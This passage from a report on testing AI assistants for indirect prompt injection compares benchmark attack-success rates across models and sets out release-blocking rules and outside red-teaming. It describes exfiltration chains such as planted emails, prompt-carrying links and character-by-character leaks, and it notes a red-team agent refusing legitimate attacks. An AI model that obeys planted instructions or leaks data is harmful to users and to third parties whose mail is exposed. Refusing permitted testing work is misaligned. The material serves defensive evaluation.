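The figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The two tests roughly agree on which models are weak, but the order among the strongest models is much less certain. The FrontierBreach intervals for GPT-6 Astra (3.8% to 11.4%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (5.8% to 14.2%) overlap considerably, so the test gives little reason to prefer one to the other, though it separates Gemini 4 Carbon from Fable 5.2.

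FrontierBreach's figures are also ambiguous. The note under its leaderboard gives "k=5", which could mean either that an attack counts if any of five attempts works or that the figure is an average over five attempts. If it is an average, the chance of at least one success in five attempts on Fable 5.2 could be as high as 41%.

Google's own figure is even harder to interpret. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the model followed planted instructions in 0.7% of cases in Google's tests, but "cases" could mean attempts or scenarios. Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, judged the model's resistance world-class but complained that he often couldn't tell what the report's scores meant.

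### How fast the models are improving

Comparing models within one test avoids most of these problems. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Opus 5 (July 2026) in the same way. The table gives their results without added safeguards and with extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason before it acts.

| Test | Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Attempts | 31.5% | 3.70% |
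| | Scenarios | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 |
| Coding | Attempts | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| | Scenarios | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | Attempts | 7.14% | 0.54% |
| | Scenarios | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% |

Opus 5 is clearly more resistant, but the size of the improvement depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. In the coding test, the success rate per attempt fell by a factor of about twelve, while the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded fell by less than half. The attacker in that test had practised on earlier models, which may have favoured Opus 5.

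OpenAI's models improved by a similar margin. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Gray Swan results of 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for its successor, Astra. On FrontierBreach, xAI's rate fell from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7.

A newer model can be less safe than its predecessor. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 31.4% on FrontierBreach, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 50.0%, a difference too large to be chance.

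Tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic has stopped reporting Gray Swan's previous benchmark because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI has retired two of its own for the same reason. AgentDojo, the 2024 benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES, is still useful for comparing two defences on one model, since both face the same planted attacks.

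### Why the results disagree

An assistant's resistance depends heavily on the kind of work it does and the kind of content it handles, and Mythos 5 is the clearest example. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers beat it only 2.6% of the time within 15 attempts, which Anthropic described in June 2026 as the best result so far on that benchmark. In Anthropic's browser test, 29.7% of attempts against the same model succeeded. Neither test used additional safeguards. Attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding test, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer. A company that runs an assistant in a browser therefore learns little about its resistance from a coding score.

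Settings also affect resistance, and the effect can differ between tests. Extended thinking made Opus 4.8 more resistant in the coding test, where the attack success rate fell from 17.44% to 7.03%, but less resistant in a browser, where it rose from 17.8% to 31.5%.

Safeguards produce some of the largest gaps between reported scores for the same model. VentureBeat reported from the Opus 4.8 system card that safeguards cut the model's attack success rate in the browser from 31.5% to 0.5%. The later Opus 5 card gives 0.08% (one success in 1,290 attempts) for Opus 4.8 with Auto Mode. Anthropic calls Auto Mode its strongest set of safeguards, so the 0.5% and 0.08% figures probably describe different configurations.

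Comparisons between companies often mix models tested with safeguards and models tested without them. In Anthropic's Gray Swan results, the Claude models had no extra safeguards, while competitors' models were tested through their public services, which may have had some. That would favour the competitors, so it can't explain Claude's lead. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled.

An attack's measured success rate depends at least as much on the strength of the attacker as on the model. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and ran it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, humans beat the automated search, so neither kind of attacker is always stronger. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on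 AI systems* points out that weak attacks reveal little about a system's susceptibility. Google's own attack programs refine each planted text and try it against many different conversations, because a real attacker wouldn't know what the user had been discussing.

A maker can also test a model with the same kind of attacker it trained the model against. OpenAI uses GPT-Red for both. In the GPT-Red tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt. Even if the attempts were independent, the chance of a success within 15 attempts would be only about 3%, whereas Gray Swan's attacks achieved 8.5%. The choice of scenarios could explain part of the gap, but the model's unfamiliarity with the attacker is at least as likely a cause.

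The three versions of GPT-5.6 also rank differently on different tests. The OpenAI figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the others come from Anthropic's report of the Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model | OpenAI's test, per attempt | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
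| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two tests rank the versions in exactly opposite orders. Luna had the best results in OpenAI's figures, but Gray Swan's attacks beat it most often. The number of attempts may explain part of the reversal. If Sol's failures are concentrated in a few scenarios and Luna's are spread over many, extra attempts help the attacker more against Luna. The two tests also used different attacks.

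The same model can also score differently on two versions of one benchmark. Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's report and 27.0% in OpenAI's, both within 15 attempts. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from early 2026, and OpenAI used 1,810, some of them from a second round in April. For the same reason, Opus 5's 2.0% in July isn't proof that it is more resistant than Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 2.3% on the December tracker.

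OpenAI's card for Astra shows how much one model's results can differ between tests. In one test, a browsing agent could reach a simulated message board filled with instructions to take actions such as disclosing private information. Sol followed them in 52% of samples, compared with a failure rate of 3.77% in the GPT-Red test. Astra followed them in none. OpenAI classifies this as a test of communication between agents, but the text on the board is an ordinary indirect prompt injection. The test's designers had revised it repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often Sol would fail in normal use. It does show that someone looking for a weakness in Sol could find one that the GPT-Red test had missed.

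Some published rates for "prompt injection" measure direct attacks, where the attacker is the user, rather than how an assistant treats a stranger's email. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI also ran direct tests, and Sol failed 0.05% of them. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes hostile prompts sent straight to 15 models. GPT-5.4 failed 2.7% of the time when the attacker sent one message and 24.7% when the attacker could continue the conversation, which is useful evidence that persistence helps attackers.

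It also matters who runs the test. Makers see more of their own systems, but they choose which results to publish. PromptArmor sells protection for AI agents and advertises the high success rates of its attacks, so it has reason to prefer attacks that work. That may be why Opus 5 scored 10.0% on FrontierBreach and 2.0% with Gray Swan, though the longer tasks could also explain the difference. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls what it publishes, but it also provides testing tools to the companies it ranks. It is mildly reassuring that an Nvidia model came last on prompt injection even though Gray Swan developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia.

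### What a model's score leaves out

Most benchmarks place the hostile text where the model is certain to read it. Anthropic, for example, chose its browser scenarios so that the agent always saw the attack. A benchmark can therefore overstate the risk from an email that the assistant's search might never retrieve.

For links, the benchmarks err in the other direction and can understate the risk. Anthropic defines prompt injection as an instruction hidden in the results of an agent's tools. This excludes a prompt carried in a link, which the product submits as the user's own. A model that scored 0% on every benchmark in this section could therefore have carried out the prompts in SearchLeak and RovoBlast, and no tester would have counted that as a failure of the model.

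An attack may succeed without the model obeying any malicious instruction, and a test that counts obeyed instructions would miss it. In August 2026 Willison wrote about Rehberger's exploit against Claude Code, and a reader pointed out that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings lead to the harm.

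Assistants can also leak data without an attacker. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Astra's rate of data exfiltration was 4.3% without a policy telling it when to ask the user for confirmation and 4.5% with one. The tasks were deliberately difficult, but real offices have the same kind of confusion.

The exits through which data can leave also lie outside the model. Suppose a thousand Daybook users each receive a planted email, their assistants read it, and the model follows the email's instructions 2% of the time. If the app loads outside images, the attacker gets data from about 20 people. A model that followed the instructions a tenth as often would reduce that to about two. If the maker kept the old model and closed every exit, about 20 assistants would still follow the instructions, but no data would reach the attacker.

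## Who should test, when, and what should block a release?

In most companies, different teams control whether Daybook loads outside images and how well its model resists planted text. Product security, the engineers who look for flaws in the ordinary software, should own the links that open the assistant, the code that displays its answers, its permissions and every route by which data can leave over the network. The model team should own resistance to planted text, including the training and the classifiers.

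Someone also has to be responsible for the attack chain that crosses both. SearchLeak relied on faults in Copilot's search page and display code, and on Bing's search by image. Bing's part was hardly a fault to the Bing team, since search by image works by fetching pictures. Only someone following the whole chain had a reason to object. That person needs the authority to delay a release and to make one team fix something that mainly harms another team's product.

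Many companies license their model, so the model team works for a supplier and doesn't test the finished product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says its agent tests are designed to measure the model apart from the safeguards around it. If Daybook's maker used that model, it would have useful figures for the model but none for its own links, display code or exits.

### Changes that call for a new test

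A security team with 500 applications may test each of them once a year or less, according to Help Net Security's *Training an AI agent to attack LLM applications like a real adversary* (2026). The article describes a testing product from Novee, a security firm that benefits if yearly tests look inadequate. But an assistant can change a lot in a year, and a model update can alter its behaviour even if nobody changes the product's code.

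| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model, or new settings for the old one | Every complete chain that includes the model, and the harmless tasks |
| New connector | The inventory, and every chain that uses the new data or the new source of outside text |
| New memory feature | Whether outside text gets stored, and what it does in later conversations |
| New link parameter | Link handling on every page and program that reads it |
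| New permitted domain | Whether any service there fetches addresses or lets a stranger collect data |

The last two need no model, so the team can run those tests automatically on every new version. A memory feature requires the most new testing of any change on the list. It adds one entry and one authority, so Daybook's 60 combinations would become 6 × 4 × 4 = 96 before the team discards the impossible ones.

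A permitted service may add a feature that fetches URLs, or a supplier may update the model, without the team doing anything. The team should therefore use a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, and repeat the tests on a schedule.

### Outside testers

Outside testers have no stake in the launch date, and they try things the product's own engineers no longer notice. The table compares three published exercises: the competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the bug bounty in Anthropic's card, and an automated test in *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (Help Net Security, 2026).

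| | Arena competition | Live bug bounty | Automated red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Gray Swan, with AI companies and government institutes | Gray Swan and Anthropic | Dreadnode, a security firm |
| Length | Three weeks | One week | About three hours |
| Coverage | 13 models, 41 scenarios | Several models, 11 scenarios | One model, 68 harmful goals |
| Attacks that worked | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model | 0.19% to 14.29%, depending on the model | 85% |
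| Published cost | $40,000 in prizes | Prizes of unstated value | One operator's time |

The competition's prizes came to less than $5 for each of the 8,648 successful attacks, excluding staff and computing costs. The UK AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios, and both it and its US counterpart received all the attack data. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and can turn them into regression tests.

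Participants had an easier job than real attackers, because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Even so, Dziemian and colleagues show that the number of successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the competition didn't find all the models' weaknesses. A company that stops testing after three weeks will probably miss some too.

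In the bug bounty, expert attackers didn't know which model they faced, and each could submit only one successful attack per scenario per model, which rewarded breadth. Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tied for the lowest rate of successful attacks at 0.19%, compared with 3.08% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The scenarios covered coding, computer use and other tools but had no category for web browsing, where Opus 4.8 without safeguards did far worse than Sonnet 5.

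Anthropic ran its models in the bounty without its products' extra protections, and calls the results a lower bound on the deployed systems' robustness. This bound is reasonable for text planted in a file or an email, but not for faults that the product adds, such as the one in Claude Desktop's links.

Outsiders have to attack the product to find such faults. Cato's team did this with AI agents when it found ReLeak. The team found three working routes out of a product that Microsoft had been defending against this kind of attack for over a year. The method's efficiency is unknown because Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the cost or the number of failed prompts.

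The Dreadnode test is a poor guide to how long such work takes. Its agent ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout, a mid-sized open model from April 2025, but these tried to make the model produce harmful or biased content, which doesn't require planting an email and waiting for a leak. A full assessment with the same tool takes closer to days. Help Net Security also reports that the attacking agent sometimes refused to attack because its own model classified the tester's goal as harmful. A team using such agents should count these refusals separately, or it may mistake them for attacks that the product resisted.

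It is still worth paying people to find these attacks, but the rewards look low for the effort involved. For example, OpenAI paid Zenity $1,111 and Atlassian paid $6,000 for RovoBlast, while Aim Security's team spent three months on Copilot. At those prices, most of those who do the work will be companies that want the publicity.

### What should block a release

A reproducible zero-click leak should block a release, whatever the model's average score. A leak means that a canary reached the listener. It is reproducible if a second tester, following written steps on the version due for release, can make it happen again within a number of runs the company set in advance. With 200 runs, a leak that occurs 1% of the time has an 87% chance of reappearing, and one that occurs 0.1% of the time has an 18% chance. The rule would therefore catch most leaks that an attacker could rely on, but leave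 many of the rarest to judgement.

A high average benchmark score doesn't excuse an attack that works reliably, because attackers don't choose their attacks at random. If Daybook resists 99% of the attacks in a benchmark but one email reliably extracts login codes, attackers will send that email, and being careful won't protect users.

The same rule should cover a link whose prompt runs automatically and leaks data. The user has to click the link, but the software fault occurs every time, and making the assistant wait for the user to press Enter before it runs the prompt removes the fault.

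People will argue much less about whether a canary arrived than about a severity score, though some companies might prefer to block any release with a flaw above a certain score. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* reports that SearchLeak's ratings ranged from medium to critical, so a release could pass or fail depending on whose rating the company used.

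Other failures need judgement, such as when the model followed a planted instruction but no data left, or when a leak occurred once and did not recur. The team should consider how many attempts a skilled attacker would need, how many people one success could reach, and whether the victim could undo the damage. The table applies these considerations to invented failures in Daybook.

| Failure | Attempts needed | Reach | Can the user undo it? | Decision |
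|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes a summary wrong in an obvious way | 20 | One user | Yes, by reading the mail | Release and keep working on it |
| An email makes Daybook leave an urgent message out of a summary | 50 | One user | Not once the deadline passes | Release after the software, not the model, lists every message |
| An invitation makes Daybook move a meeting and notify the guests | 200 | One user and the guests | The meeting, but not the notices | Release after adding a confirmation for notices |
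| A shared file makes Daybook move every meeting in a team's calendar | 500 | A whole team | Yes, from a saved copy | Release to a small group first |

The second row resembles a scenario from the arena competition, in which a marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The attack leaks no data, and the user could quickly reverse the change, but only if they knew about it. The company should agree on its limits before testing starts, because nobody knows then whose launch they will delay.

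Product managers will object that a blocking rule would keep useful assistants off the market, because someone with enough effort can probably get some data out of any of them. Even with Anthropic's safeguards, an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against Sonnet 5 at least once in 5 of 40 coding scenarios. Many people find these products useful every day, and nobody has publicly confirmed a criminal theft through EchoLeak or ReLeak.

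But the rule targets an attack chain, and a company can usually break the chain without giving up the product. It can keep the attacker's content out, remove the permission the attack needs, or stop data from leaving, even if the model stays just as easy to fool. Daybook, for example, could launch with outside images blocked and lose only some pictures. After release, the company can switch off the affected feature while engineers work on a proper fix. If Microsoft had blocked outside images in Copilot as soon as it received the EchoLeak report, it would have removed the zero-click form of the attack months earlier.

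The objection is stronger for browser agents, because opening whatever page a task requires is the purpose of the product and also the way data can leak out. Their makers can still reduce the agent's authority, for example by having it browse logged out until the user grants it access to one site. That would make many chores slower, and a careful company might lose customers to a careless one. The restriction still seems worthwhile, because a mailbox contains private information from other people who never chose to use the assistant.

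### Looking for the same fault elsewhere

When a company fixes one flaw, it should also search for variants, meaning the same fault elsewhere in its products. Varonis says its three Copilot disclosures of 2026 (Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch) share the pattern of one click on a legitimate-looking link.

The sequence of reports and fixes suggests that what one Microsoft team knew did not reach every team that needed it. Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, before Microsoft had finished fixing Reprompt, which put its prompt in the same link parameter of the same product. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published searches that customers could run on their mail to find links with memory-planting prompts, but SearchLeak followed in June and CoSnitch stayed open until August. Microsoft may instead have looked for variants and missed these.

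A search for variants starts with a general description of the fault, for example "text from a web address reaches the model before the user sends it", without the details of the attack. Engineers then look for every place in the company's code where this can happen, including old undocumented settings, and test each one. They also look for and test the ways data could leave the system. After SearchLeak, that would have meant looking for other ways to send data through Bing, such as the one later shown in ReLeak. The lasting fix is to put the safeguard in shared code that every page must use, with an automatic test that fails if a page bypasses it.

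A variant of an attack can also get around the fix. The Hacker News describes ZombieAgent, a variant of an earlier attack on ChatGPT. ZombieAgent sent data out one character at a time through addresses prepared in advance, which a rule that only stops the model from composing new addresses could miss. Testers should try to defeat each fix as well as confirm that it stops the original attack.

### What OWASP, MITRE and NIST provide

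The main public lists and US guidance documents give testers a shared vocabulary and some advice, but none sets a pass mark for these attacks.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. Its December 2025 list for AI agents begins with agent goal hijacking. Both lists name risks and suggest countermeasures. If a supplier says it has tested a product "against the OWASP Top 10", the buyer learns which risk categories the testers considered, but not which attack chains they ran or how many attempts they made.

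MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques attackers use against AI systems. Microsoft used its entries for prompt injection and memory poisoning to label the promotional links meant to plant memories. It took the label for the malicious link itself from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer attacks. Daybook's team could label its 41 chains in the same way to see which techniques it had never tried. ATLAS doesn't define how well a product must resist any technique.

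The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has run experiments on agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. NIST concludes that shared test sets need continual improvement and that tests must be adaptive. This advice is sound, but companies don't have to follow it.

More specific guidance is still being written. In January 2026, CAISI asked for examples and best practices in a Federal Register notice (2026). It received more than 80 substantive replies, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam's *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026). NIST planned to draft security controls for agents by early autumn and finish them by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). In November, NIST published a draft of Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning*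 (2026), which classifies attacks and defines terms for later standards to use.

The centre, CAISI, was renamed CAISSI after an executive order directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Under its new name, it helped write NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Companies that deploy such agents may also use the practices.

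These practices cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor "any adversarial source" directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed. If a stranger's email made Daybook leak its user's mail, that would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, not a control incident. A company that based its release checks on this definition alone would therefore miss every attack of the EchoLeak type. The recommended controls are more useful than the definition, because minimal permissions and a strict list of allowed destinations behind a monitored gateway limit the damage whether the agent goes wrong by itself or because of an attacker.
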